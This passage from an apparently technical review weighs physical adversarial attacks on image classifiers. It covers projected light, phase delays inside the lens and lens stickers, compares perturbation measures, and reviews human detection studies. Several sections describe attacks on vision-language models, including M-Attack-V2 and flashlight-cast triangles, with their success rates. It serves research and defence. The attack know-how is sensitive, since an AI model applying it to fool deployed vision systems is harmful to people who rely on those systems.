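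Huang and Ling's test with a single coloured square is strong evidence for this reading, though the reading is still an inference. A bright square should produce a very large maximum, but its reported l-infinity distance is only 0.78 times its l2 distance.

The table gives the figures on one scale. An average colour distance gives only a lower limit for the RMS, because an uneven change has a larger RMS than an even one with the same average.

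| Reported figure | Assumed meaning | RMS | l2 norm at 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPAD, 2.1/255 to 6.9/255 | RMS | 2.1/255 to 6.9/255 | 3.2 to 10.5 |
| OPAD, 2.1/255 to 6.9/255 | Average colour distance | At least 1.2/255 to 4.0/255 | At least 1.8 to 6.1 |
| SPAA, 6.3 to 11.8 | Average colour distance | At least 3.6/255 to 6.8/255 | At least 5.5 to 10.3 |
| Digital l-infinity limit of 4/255 | Largest permitted change | At most 4/255 | At most 6.1 |
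| Digital l-infinity limit of 8/255 | Largest permitted change | At most 8/255 | At most 12.2 |

OPAD and SPAA therefore made changes of roughly similar size, but whether either used fainter patterns than the other depends on how the OPAD figure was calculated.

### Comparison with digital limits

Researchers who study digital attacks use several limits, often called budgets. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sets an l-infinity limit of 8/255 for PGD and three similar attacks. An example in *R-LPIPS* (2023) allows 0.05, or about 13/255, on a 100-label version of ImageNet. The digital attack by Xu and colleagues described earlier used 4/255.

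The projected changes are no larger on average than some standard digital limits allow, which weakens the claim that a physical attack must always change the picture much more than a digital one. But a digital limit applies to every pixel value, so an average below the limit doesn't show that every change is below it. A photograph with an RMS change of 4/255 can contain a patch that changed by 30/255.

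The limit set for a digital attack can also be larger than the smallest change that works. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, Luo and colleagues report an average l2 norm of 1.28 for PGD and 0.39 for C&W, an attack that searches for a small l2 change. In RMS terms, these are 5.9/255 and 1.8/255, although C&W's largest single change was about twice PGD's. To test whether attacks with light need larger changes than digital ones, researchers would have to find the smallest successful change in both settings, with the same object, classifier and target. In OPAD's book test, the search for the minimum with light covered only four strengths and had no matching digital test.

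Reported distances can be puzzling even for digital attacks. Luo and colleagues list an average l2 norm of about 1.9 for two attacks on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit. Changing every value in such a picture by the full 8/255 would give a norm of only 1.74, so either those attacks went slightly over the limit or the researchers calculated the distance in some other way.

### Measures meant to be closer to vision

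Because norms are crude guides to appearance, researchers often report other measures beside them.

**PSNR**, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the RMS change in decibels (dB). With pixel values from 0 to 1, it is −20 times the base-10 logarithm of the RMS. An RMS change of 4/255 gives 36 dB, and 8/255 gives 30 dB. PSNR adds no information about vision to the l2 norm, and it also ignores where a change is and what shape it has.

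**ΔE** is the difference between two colours. The version in the SPAA and CAPAA papers, CIEDE2000, converts each colour into lightness, a red–green value and a blue–yellow value. It then weights differences in lightness, colourfulness and hue to match human judgements more closely. Li and colleagues chose it over lp norms, which include l2 and l-infinity, because they consider it closer to human vision. But the formula compares one pair of colours at a time, so its average over a picture doesn't reflect whether the changed pixels form a conspicuous shape.

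**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures by their average brightness, contrast and structure, usually in small windows. It equals 1 for identical pictures. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, give the common form for two grey pictures x and y:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average pixel value, σ is the standard deviation, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which measures how closely the two pictures vary together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. SSIM changes little under uniform brightening but is very sensitive to faint texture in a smooth area. Noise alone can lower it. By this formula, two photographs of the same blank wall with noise of 2/255 score only about 0.88.

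The next table shows these measures for three changes to a plain grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with an SSIM window about 11 pixels wide. All three changes have the same RMS, 5/255, and so the same PSNR, 34 dB.

| Change | l-infinity | Average ΔE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture becomes 5/255 brighter | 5/255 | 1.9 | 0.999 |
| Fine stripes, 5/255 above and below the grey | 5/255 | 1.9 | 0.70 |
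| A square covering 4% of the picture becomes 25/255 brighter | 25/255 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

The square has by far the lowest average ΔE, although its own ΔE is nearly 9 and it has a sharp outline.

The coloured square in Huang and Ling's tests also scored better than SPAA's weakest patterns on ΔE and SSIM. But its l2 distance was larger, at 8.0 to 8.4 compared with 6.3 to 6.6 for SPAA. Huang and Ling base their claim that SPAA is stealthier on l2 and l-infinity, which happen to agree with the visual impression here.

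The square's reported average ΔE of 2.4 to 2.5 is still surprisingly high for its size. The square measures 41 by 41 pixels in a projected picture of 256 by 256, or 2.6% of the area. If it also covered 2.6% of the camera's picture and nothing else changed, the ΔE within the square would have to be about 95 to produce that average, which is nearly the difference between black and white. The square may have filled more of the camera's picture, but noise, movement or scattered light probably contributed too.

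The choice of measure also affects the patterns. SPAA normally minimises the l2 distance. When Huang and Ling made it minimise ΔE instead, the average ΔE at their second-highest threshold fell from 4.0 to 3.2, while the l2 distance fell by only about 4%. The attack succeeded almost as often at that threshold, but noticeably less often at the lowest one.

### Learned measures

**LPIPS** (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) uses a neural network to compare pictures. According to *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), it runs both pictures through the network and records the outputs of the internal layers. It scales the outputs at each position to a standard length and measures the distance between them, using weights learned from people's judgements of similarity. *R-LPIPS* describes the dataset of those judgements, called BAPPS.

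LPIPS can detect changes in texture and shape that a sum over pixels treats like any other change. But it relies on a neural network, which can be fooled, and that matters when the picture being tested is itself an attack on a network. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes moving a picture towards a completely different one while keeping it within a small LPIPS distance of the original. The result looked very different to people. The paper also describes the reverse, a visually small change that produced a large LPIPS distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes can often reverse which of two pictures a metric rates as closer to a third.

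Luo and colleagues use a simpler measure. They remove the finest detail from both pictures and calculate the l2 distance between what remains, because people notice changes in smooth areas more easily than in dense texture. A projected pattern made of large blocks would score badly on this measure, since nearly all of it would remain.

None of these measures accounts for the viewer's distance or the object's size. A photograph gets the same score whether a person sees the object from 1 m or 15 m away.

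### The case against norms, and why they remain

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter argued in 2018 that a small lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike. The half-pixel shift above shows why it is not necessary, since the pictures look the same despite the large distance between them.

Hameed and György give an example of why l2 and l-infinity distances are not sufficient. They altered a handwritten 3 with two attacks. With pixel values from 0 to 1, both results had an l2 distance of about 2.7 from the original and an l-infinity distance, the largest change to any pixel, of about 1.0. Their l1 distances, the sums of all the changes, also nearly matched. One picture was almost unreadable, while a person could easily recognise the other as a 3. Their SSIM scores differed, at 0.39 and 0.58. The example is convincing about legibility, but it is weaker evidence about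 whether people notice faint changes, because both digits are obviously altered.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* attributes the mismatch partly to lp norms treating all pixels alike, when some, such as those along edges, matter more to people. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), people helped select pictures during the search for an attack, and their choices could differ from a ranking by l1 distance.

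Pixel norms are hard to replace. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* found them in 27 of the 32 attack papers it surveyed. Its behavioural study found that SSIM and distances based on neural networks also failed to fit human perception. Sharif and his co-authors had also criticised the alternatives, which, like pixel norms, can't handle a slight rotation or shift.

Norms are also convenient. There are exact formulas for the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's decision, and PGD can enforce an l-infinity limit by clipping each value to the allowed range. SSIM is harder to work with. Hameed and György had to limit its two factors separately, and their method is not guaranteed to find the best solution. A shared norm also lets researchers compare attacks and defences across papers.

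A very small l-infinity limit can still be useful as a precaution. If no pixel on a given screen changes by a visible amount, the shape of the pattern hardly matters. This reasoning is less safe for a physical object, because the contrast also depends on how dark the surface is.

### What a comparable report would state

A reader could compare a projector attack with a digital one if the report gave:

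- the projector's setting for the clean photograph, and the distance from a photograph taken with the projector off;
- the place and resolution at which the researchers measured, the scale of the pixel values, and whether those values are proportional to light;
- the formula for each distance, with the RMS and the largest change at the classifier's input;
- the distance between repeated photographs of the unaltered scene, taken with the same camera settings;
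- a map of ΔE or its value in the worst area, beside the average;
- the contrast of the pattern on the object, measured with a light meter, and the distance from which a bystander would see it;
- the smallest change that worked for each object and target, including how often weaker ones failed.

Li and colleagues come close to the last of these. They count an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier and its ΔE stays within a cap, and they plot the success rate for a range of caps.

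## Studies of people: what observers notice

Vision scientists test observers to find out whether people can see a change, and a few researchers have run such tests with adversarial pictures on screens. There is much less evidence on projected light.

### How researchers measure a contrast threshold

If a tester asks whether a pattern is visible, a cautious person will say no to a faint pattern that a bolder person would report. To avoid this problem, a forced-choice test shows the observer two pictures, only one of which contains the pattern, and the observer has to pick that one, even if they are guessing. Someone who sees nothing will be right 50% of the time, which is the chance level. The tester repeats this at many contrasts and plots the share of correct answers. The resulting psychometric curve rises from 50% towards 100%, and the contrast threshold is the contrast at which the observer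 reaches a chosen share of correct answers, often 75%.

*Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) describes a test of this kind with distorted photographs. Five observers picked the distorted picture from a pair, at 20 strengths of distortion with 15 repeats each, for a total of 1,500 choices. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers and took the 75% point as the threshold.

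An observer who sees the pattern in half of the trials and guesses in the rest will score about 75%. A pattern at the threshold is therefore visible about half the time, and only a pattern well below it is imperceptible in the strict sense. Showing that a pattern is imperceptible takes many trials. With 100 answers, someone who guesses every time will usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score of 55% proves little. A study needs about 800 answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 55% from guessing.

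Some tests show one picture at a time and ask whether it is altered. The chance rate for catching altered pictures is not 50% in these tests, because a person who answers "altered" every time will catch them all. So the tester also has to count false alarms, the clean pictures that people call altered.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022), participants saw two pictures in turn and had up to 10 seconds to say whether they were completely identical. The researchers balanced the order of the pictures and corrected for people who tended to answer "different". Every tenth trial showed two obviously different pictures to check that participants were paying attention. The perturbations targeted cells in the brain's visual system instead of a classifier, but the same procedure would work for either.

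### Which patterns the eye sees best

Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the threshold contrast, so a person who can just detect stripes of 0.5% contrast has a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function plots this number against spatial frequency. For steady stripes in good light, the curve typically peaks between 2 and 5 cycles per degree, where the threshold is around 0.5%. Individual observers can differ from these textbook values for plain stripes by a factor of two or more.

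Sensitivity falls steeply for finer stripes, towards the acuity limit of about 30 cycles per degree, and more gently for coarser ones. The visual system responds mostly to differences between neighbouring areas, so people can miss a gradual change in brightness across a wall even when the two ends differ by several per cent.

In the optical example, the finest patterns that reach the whole-frame classifier lie near this peak, so an attacker must use very broad gradients to exploit the eye's weaknesses.

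### What raises or lowers the threshold

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, collected several influences on visibility into one formula for adversarial pictures. For background brightness, they use a rule from research on video coding. It takes the brightest value I, out of 255, among a pixel and its eight neighbours, and gives the smallest noticeable change as

17 × (1 − √(I/127)) + 3, if I is at most 127

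3 × (I − 127)/128 + 3, if I is higher

The resulting threshold is 20 steps for black, 3 for mid-grey and 6 for white. Above mid-grey, it stays close to 2.3% of the pixel value, in line with Weber's law, which holds that people notice relative differences. The rule allows much larger changes in dark areas. This makes sense on a screen, because dark pixels give off very little light and reflections from the room can hide small differences. But a dark object in a well-lit room still reflects plenty of light, so an attacker cannot count on the same tolerance.

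Texture raises the threshold because detail already on a surface masks added detail, making it harder to see. Liu and colleagues altered blocks of 3 by 3 pixels by 100 steps and found the changes easy to spot in a smooth area but hard to recognise in a textured one. Their formula divides the visibility of a change by the standard deviation of the surrounding pixels. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) uses the same effect, with a mask that steers the perturbation towards areas of high entropy, where pixel values vary a lot.

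Colour also affects what observers notice. The *GreedyFool* formula gives green a weight of 0.587, red 0.299 and blue 0.114, the usual weights for converting a colour picture to grey. A change in blue therefore alters apparent brightness about a fifth as much as an equal change in green. The eye is also poor at resolving fine detail that differs only in colour. A projector can use both facts if the classifier responds to blue and the surface reflects it.

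A short look gives the eye less light and no time to search. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), 38 people saw most pictures for 63 milliseconds and had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The experiment tested whether perturbations changed people's answers, but someone could notice a perturbation and still answer correctly. A bystander can usually look for much longer. If the light itself changes over time, whether people notice also depends on their sensitivity to flicker.

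Changes are easier to detect when viewers can compare the picture with the original. In the *GreedyFool* study, 60 participants saw the clean picture on the screen and had five seconds to score the difference from 0 to 10. They gave GreedyFool's pictures lower scores than those from two other methods. The pictures were only 32 pixels wide, and in the examples shown the attack had altered one or two pixels, in one case by 247 steps. The scores rank the methods, but the researchers report no trials with two identical pictures, so it is unclear what score "no difference" would have received.

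### One pattern on a plain wall and on a textured surface

Suppose a projector puts stripes of 4 cycles per degree on a surface 2.2 m from both the camera and a bystander. Each cycle is 9.6 mm wide, coarse enough to reach the whole-frame classifier. The camera records the surface at 100/255, and the stripes move that value up and down by 4/255. If camera values are proportional to light, the contrast is

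(104 − 96) / (104 + 96) = 4%

On a plain, evenly lit wall, if the bystander's threshold is 0.5%, the stripes have eight times the contrast needed to see them. The recorded change would have to shrink to 0.5/255 to bring them down to the threshold. A brighter surface lowers the contrast, but even at 250/255, a change of 4/255 has a contrast of 1.6%, about three times the threshold. If the camera applies a typical tone curve, the contrast of the stripes on the original surface rises to about 9%.

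A surface's texture can hide projected stripes that people would see on a plain surface. In classic masking experiments, observers look for faint stripes on top of stronger ones. The contrast they need to detect the faint stripes grows roughly as the 0.6 power of the stronger stripes' contrast. The table applies this rule to a surface whose own texture has the same frequency and direction as the projected stripes.

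| Surface | Approximate threshold | Contrast of the 4% stripes relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5% | 8 times |
| Texture of 10% contrast | 3% | 1.3 times |
| Texture of 30% contrast | 5.8% | 0.7 times |

On the strongest texture, people would often miss the stripes, though they might still find them slightly more often than by guessing. Real textures mask the stripes less when their detail is much finer or coarser than the stripes, or runs in another direction. One plain area within the projected picture could also reveal the attack. Still, a knitted cardigan should hide far more than a smooth mug, and the cardigan was also the object on which all 16 OPAD attacks worked.

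The *GreedyFool* rule for background brightness would give a different answer for the plain wall. Its threshold at 100/255 is 4.9 steps, so a change of 4 would count as invisible. But the rule is based on each pixel's immediate surroundings, while the eye combines evidence from many stripes, so it should not be used to declare a broad pattern invisible.

### Detection studies on digital images

Redgrave and Czajka (2025) ran the largest detection study here for their paper on defending classifiers, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people online. After seeing examples of clean, faintly perturbed and strongly perturbed pictures, each participant judged 50 bird photographs (224 by 224 pixels) as perturbed or not. The photographs came in ten groups of five, each with a clean version and versions with l-infinity limits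 of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

Observers almost always missed the faintest changes. They identified the perturbed pictures more often than not at 4/255, and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favourable to the attacker. Its method, M-Attack-V2, alters pictures to mislead commercial vision-language models. Participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean pictures in random order and labelled each one as perturbed or clean. Although they were looking for changes, they identified 42% of the perturbed pictures when the perturbation limit was 16/255, and only 27.4% when it was 8/255.

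Lowering the perturbation limit made the attack less reliable. On one commercial model, the success rate fell from 100% at 16/255 to 98% at 8/255 and 57% at 4/255. On another, it fell from 94% to 69% and then 20% at the same limits.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

At the same limit of 8/255, one group of participants caught over 80% of the altered pictures and the other caught 27.4%. Caution could explain part of the difference. In the M-Attack-V2 study, people wrongly labelled only 2% of the clean pictures as perturbed at the higher limit and 6.9% at the lower one, so they seem to have answered "perturbed" only when they were fairly sure.

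A standard calculation from signal detection theory separates a viewer's caution from their eyesight. It assumes that each picture gives the viewer an impression of being perturbed, that the strength of this impression varies partly at random, and that the viewer answers "perturbed" when it passes a personal cut-off. The calculation then uses the two error rates to estimate how often the same viewer would be right with a neutral cut-off, where guessing gives 50%.

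| Limit in the M-Attack-V2 study | Perturbed pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Estimated share correct with a neutral cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 82% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 67% |

The estimates are rough because they are based on averages over ten groups of users, but participants could clearly tell the two kinds of picture apart at both limits. The 58% that "passed" were not imperceptible as a set.

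Caution alone doesn't explain the gap. For the bird study to imply the same eyesight at 8/255, its participants would have had to flag about 48% of the clean photographs. Redgrave and Czajka plot the actual false-alarm rate beside the other rates but do not correct for it. It was probably much lower, since people who almost always miss changes of 1/255 are unlikely to call half of the clean pictures perturbed.

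The instructions and the mix of pictures probably contributed. Four fifths of the bird photographs were perturbed, compared with half of the pictures in the other study. Each participant also saw every bird in five versions, and so could compare the perturbed versions with the clean one. The examples at the start showed participants what to look for.

A second test of M-Attack-V2 suggests that the pattern of a perturbation also affects how noticeable it is. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a limit of 16/255, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from its predecessor. AnyAttack stood out far more than SSA-CWA, although its average l2 change was slightly smaller. Because all 40 pictures were perturbed and participants had to pick exactly half, the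 figures rank the attacks but don't show how often people noticed a perturbation.

Neither paper reports how large the pictures appeared to participants. If a photograph 224 pixels across is 6 cm wide on a screen 50 cm away, its finest stripes have about 16 cycles per degree. If the photograph is enlarged to 15 cm, they have fewer than 7, and the eye is much more sensitive to stripes that coarse. The 2018 study with brief displays avoided this uncertainty by fixing the viewing distance at 61 cm and the picture's width at 14.2 degrees.

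The size at which people notice a perturbation also varies between studies. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), people did no better than chance (50%) against two attacks with a perturbation budget of 12, and scored around 60% at 16. At a budget of 20, they scored only 54% against one of these attacks, which fooled the system 99.8% of the time. A stronger perturbation should not be harder to see, so differences of a few points in this study may be noise.

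In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of original and altered pictures side by side. They rated each difference 1 if it was imperceptible, 2 if it was perceptible but not annoying, and 3 if it was annoying. The average stayed below 2 for perturbation budgets up to 8, though most people could still have seen a difference. At budgets of 16 and 32, the average exceeded 2.5, so more than half of the ratings must have been "annoying".

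Someone reviewing a photograph of a projected attack is in a similar position to these participants. The cameras in the OPAD and SPAA experiments also recorded changes of only a few steps on average. But projected patterns are usually coarser than digital ones, so people may detect them at higher rates than those above.

### The missing test with projected light

We can learn little from a screen study about what a bystander would notice. Someone in the room sees the object at its real size and brightness, with two eyes, and can walk closer or look from the side, while someone at a screen sees only what the camera recorded. If the perturbation is projected, a hand in the beam casts a shadow where the pattern is missing. The edge of the projected picture, the brightening when the projector comes on and the projector itself may be easier to notice than the perturbation.

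The papers on natural-looking light described below, like the projector papers, report no tests of whether people in the room notice the perturbations. Someone may have run such a test elsewhere.

A simple experiment could test whether people can see the adversarial pattern. An observer would stand at a stated distance, see the object once under uniform grey light and once under the pattern, in random order, and say which was which. Repeating this at several pattern strengths would give a psychometric curve to compare with the attack's success rate. If the attack still worked at a strength where observers could only guess, it would be imperceptible under those conditions. A second version could compare the pattern with ordinary room light to test whether people notice that a projector is on at all.

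### Light that people see but may ignore

Many attackers who use light choose visible shapes that people might take for a reflection, a street lamp or a shadow, so the relevant question is whether anyone finds the light odd.

*Adversarial Color Projection* (2022), *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022) and *Adversarial Neon Beam* (2022) put coloured beams, reflected light and neon light on traffic signs. All three papers claim, in almost the same words, that human observers struggle to tell the artificial light from natural light. They support this with photographs but describe no test with participants. They also argue that an attacker can switch the light on only when needed, whereas a sticker stays in place. This advantage reduces the number of people who might see the light, but not how visible it is to them.

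Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, also say that optical attacks have "superior concealment" because light works from a distance and leaves no trace. They add that drivers look first at a sign's digits and arrows, so changes there stand out. Their method instead places printed patches along the sign's edge.

People found attacks that use light less natural than advocates of these attacks suggest. For *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, 32 participants rated pictures of traffic signs from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Real signs averaged 4.17, signs with simulated damage 3.66, signs with laser beams 2.17 and signs with shadows 1.66. Participants had no time limit, and 17 had a background in computer vision, so they may have been more critical than passing drivers. The researchers were also comparing their own method, simulated damage, with the light-based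 attacks. Even so, the gap between real signs and signs altered by light is wide.

A rating of realism needs a clean picture for comparison. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people made 1,953 judgements of whether single pictures looked "natural and realistic". They accepted 19.0% of pictures with a conspicuous patch, 77.3% of those with a PGD perturbation of up to 16 steps, and 80.7% of those with a natural-looking camouflage. All three types were adversarial, so the results don't show how often people would have accepted clean photographs.

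Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend light attacks to vision-language models in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*. They add a coloured triangle to a picture and, in physical tests, cast it with a flashlight. In the digital tests, the triangle reduced the accuracy of four models that match pictures to labels from 93–98% to 11–36%. They also report wrong captions and answers from larger models, including identifying a backpack as a vase when the triangle was projected in a real scene.

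The researchers argue that the attack is stealthy because the triangle covers at most about 5% of a square picture and is half transparent. A larger triangle fooled the models more often, but they rejected it because it looked like a broad obstruction. They did not test any of this with observers. Even a half-transparent triangle changes the picture considerably. Where the background value is 100/255 and the triangle's is 250/255, the mixture is 175/255. The attack's success rate stayed low when the triangle's opacity was under 30%, and even at 30% the value in this example would rise to 145/255. Anyone looking at the spot would see such a triangle, so the attack depends on people dismissing it.

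### Testing attention and suspicion

People can overlook a plainly visible light if they have no reason to look for it. The attack in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) uses sunlight that falls through openings onto a shaded road. Driver-assistance software can misidentify the bright stripes as lane markings. In a test under simulated driving conditions, 83.6% of participants failed to detect the pattern.

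Sunlit stripes in a shadow have high contrast, so this result probably has little to do with the contrast threshold. Participants may not have paid attention to the stripes, or may have taken them for ordinary sunlight. People might find the same stripes easily if asked to look for unusual light. The test also took place in a simulation, not on a real road.

Someone can notice a pattern without finding it suspicious. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested for suspicion directly, though it used a printed umbrella designed to mislead a drone's tracking camera, not light. The researchers showed 200 people a video of a person holding an umbrella in a crowd on a day that was not sunny. They later asked which of several umbrellas, if any, was the most suspicious, and whether it could be used for something illegal. Only 10 people picked the adversarial umbrella, and most of those simply found its pattern unusual.

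The researchers conclude that the other 95% did not find the umbrella suspicious. The question supports a weaker claim, because a participant who found two umbrellas suspicious could have named only the more suspicious one. The researchers also concede that the umbrella may be eye-catching. It was visible by design, so the study measured only how people interpreted it. None of the papers on coloured beams, reflections or triangles reports asking people a similar question about light.

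## Experiments inside the camera's optics

An attacker can alter the image inside the camera or at the front of its lens, without changing the scene. A bystander might notice an odd device or a sticker on the camera, but only someone reviewing the camera's images could see the perturbation itself.

### Delaying light inside the lens

A lens forms a sharp point because light waves from every part of its opening arrive there in step. If some of the light arrives slightly late, the waves no longer add up perfectly and part of the light lands elsewhere. In *Light Lies*, Kim and colleagues delayed the light with a spatial light modulator (SLM), a computer-controlled grid of liquid-crystal cells. They placed it in the Fourier plane of the lens system, where light from each point of the scene spreads over the whole grid, so every cell affects the entire picture.

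The delays change the point spread function, the small spot that the optics make from a single point of light. The camera's picture is the sharp image with every point replaced by a copy of this spot. The attacker looks for the pattern of delays that minimises

λ × ‖attacked picture − original picture‖₂ − classification loss

The first term penalises changes to the picture, the second rewards mistakes, and λ sets the balance between them. The program starts with λ at 0.01, which keeps the change small, and divides it by ten whenever 150 steps fail to produce a wrong label. It stops at the first success, so it favours small perturbations but may miss the smallest.

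Delays can only move light around, so an evenly lit area stays even. Each point gains as much stray light from its neighbours as it loses to them. Delays can weaken stripes or shift them sideways, but can't give them more contrast than a perfect lens would. The changes therefore fall on edges and texture, where people find them harder to see. Kim and colleagues observed that their perturbations preserve a picture's textures, while most digital ones look like random noise.

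### The simulation on 1,000 pictures

Kim and colleagues first simulated the attack on 1,000 photographs. As a control, they tried random delays that changed the pictures by a similar amount, with an average PSNR of 33.1 dB.

| Network | Correct, no attack | Correct, calculated delays | Correct, random delays | Average PSNR of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 89.6% | 33.4% | 89.4% | 34.0 dB |
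| VGG16 | 84.0% | 26.0% | 82.8% | 33.0 dB |
| MobileNetV3 | 86.0% | 32.3% | 86.0% | 35.4 dB |

The random delays hardly affected the networks, so the loss of accuracy came from the calculation and not from the amount of distortion.

The average PSNR of 34 dB corresponds to an RMS change of about 5/255, but the values varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 10 dB for ResNet50. A picture with a PSNR one standard deviation below the average has an RMS change of about 16/255, and one with a PSNR one standard deviation above it has a change of less than 2/255. Kim and colleagues attribute the spread to some pictures that barely changed and others that the attack distorted severely without fooling the network. The average is therefore a poor guide to the size of a typical successful perturbation.

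Allowing more distortion made few of the failed attacks succeed. VGG16's accuracy was 27.0% when λ could fall to 0.0001 and 26.0% when it could fall to 0.000001. For the remaining pictures, either no pattern of delays could fool the network or the search failed to find one.

Patterns computed to fool one network also worked poorly on others, lowering their accuracy by only two to six percentage points.

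### Ordinary blur of similar size

Kim and colleagues then built the system and pointed it at ten real objects, including a screwdriver, a syringe and a ping-pong ball, from just over a metre away. ResNet50 and VGG16 labelled all ten correctly without the attack and misclassified all ten with it.

They compared this with three common lens faults: defocus; astigmatism, which focuses lines in different directions at different distances; and spherical aberration, which focuses light passing through the edge and the middle of the lens at different distances. They adjusted each fault until the pictures had about the same SSIM as the attacked ones. The RMS figures in the table come from their average PSNR values.

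| Distortion | ResNet50: correct | ResNet50: RMS change | VGG16: correct | VGG16: RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated delays | 0 of 10 | 5.5/255 | 0 of 10 | 4.9/255 |
| Defocus | 10 of 10 | 4.0/255 | 9 of 10 | 4.3/255 |
| Astigmatism | 10 of 10 | 4.0/255 | 9 of 10 | 4.4/255 |
| Spherical aberration | 10 of 10 | 4.1/255 | 9 of 10 | 4.3/255 |

The match is imperfect because pictures with equal SSIM can differ in RMS. The attack changed the pictures by about a third more than defocus did for ResNet50, and by 13% more for VGG16. A 13% difference is unlikely to explain why VGG16 got every object wrong under the attack but only one wrong under defocus. The random delays in the simulation, which did match the attack in PSNR, also support the conclusion that the direction of a distortion in image space mattered more than its size.

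The calculated delays were also much smaller than those that cause ordinary blur. They reached about 0.5 radians in either direction, or 8% of a wavelength, compared with 3 radians for the lens faults. A likely reason is that defocus delays the light smoothly from the centre of the opening to its edge, so stray light lands near its proper place and changes the picture little. But the calculated patterns contained fine waves or grain, which scatter light further.

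Strong enough blur can still make a classifier fail, even if it wasn't calculated to do so. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, applied several lens faults at five strengths to the 50,000 photographs of an ImageNet test set. At the highest strength, astigmatism lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 by almost 65 percentage points. They consider blur this strong an upper bound for a whole real picture, though it may occur on small objects, such as distant pedestrians.

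The type of blur mattered too. Müller and colleagues matched the optical faults they tested in size to a simple disc-shaped blur, yet the faults lowered accuracy by different amounts and changed which networks did best. Their follow-up, *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification* (2025), extends the tests to object detection and again finds large differences between models.

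In a test with 100 ImageNet labels, training on blurred pictures raised one network's average accuracy under ordinary lens faults by 21.7 percentage points. But an attacker who calculates the delays can look for a pattern that the training did not cover.

*Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions* combines the two approaches by searching for the most harmful blur that a real lens could plausibly have. Someone reviewing the images could see the blur and blame a cheap lens, so the attack would be inconspicuous but not imperceptible.

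### Would an image reviewer notice?

Kim and colleagues write that the attacked pictures show "no obvious visual differences" from the originals, and cite PSNR values above 30 dB as support. A PSNR above 30 dB is weak evidence that people can't see the changes. The average change on the bench was about 5/255, and participants in the bird-photograph study detected most digital perturbations of similar size.

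Delayed light may be harder to notice than a digital perturbation of the same size because it changes only edges and texture. A reviewer who never sees the undistorted picture might also mistake the change for slight softness. Kim and colleagues did not test either possibility with observers.

Ten objects are also too few to show that the attack always works. In the simulation, it failed on roughly a third of the pictures the networks had labelled correctly. All three networks date from the 2010s.

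The attack also needs access to the network's weights. *Black box phase-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers* (2025) describes a method that works without them. It delays light in one region of the Fourier plane at a time and tracks how the network's scores change. The average success rate ranged from 32% to 63% depending on the settings, and the researchers also tried the method on physical equipment. An attacker still has to see the scores and try many patterns to find one that works.

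Access to the lens system is the greatest obstacle. Fang and colleagues consider the equipment very difficult to deploy. Kim and colleagues point out that some biomedical imaging, holography and optical encryption systems already contain a modulator, so an attacker would only have to take over the computer that controls it. But someone who controls that computer may also be able to alter the image file directly, which would be much easier.

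### Stickers on the lens

A sticker on the lens needs far less equipment but gives the attacker less control. The dots in *Adversarial camera stickers* are small and solid on the transparent sheet, but the camera records them as large, faint smudges. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot only makes the smudge fainter. The researchers photographed 50 printed dots to learn how they would appear, then limited their program to positions and colours they knew they could reproduce.

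The sticker stays the same as the camera moves, so one pattern has to work from many angles and distances. The researchers tested this on five videos of 1,000 frames each, showing a keyboard, a street sign or a coffee mug. ResNet-50 gave the attacker's chosen label in 43% to 61% of the frames and the correct one in 19% to 33%. They don't report results for the same videos without the sticker, but ordinary mistakes would rarely make the chosen label more common than the correct one in every video. One of the chosen labels, "space bar" for a keyboard, was an easier target than most.

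The researchers describe the dots as "mostly-imperceptible" in their introduction but later acknowledge that the overlay is visible in every case. They expect people to dismiss it as dust, so it is inconspicuous at best. Each dot is about 80 pixels across in a picture 224 pixels wide. At 30% opacity, as in one of the paper's illustrations, a dot with a value of 50/255 would darken a background of 200/255 by 45 steps at its centre. The dot fades towards its edge, which makes it less noticeable, but 45 steps is still a large change.

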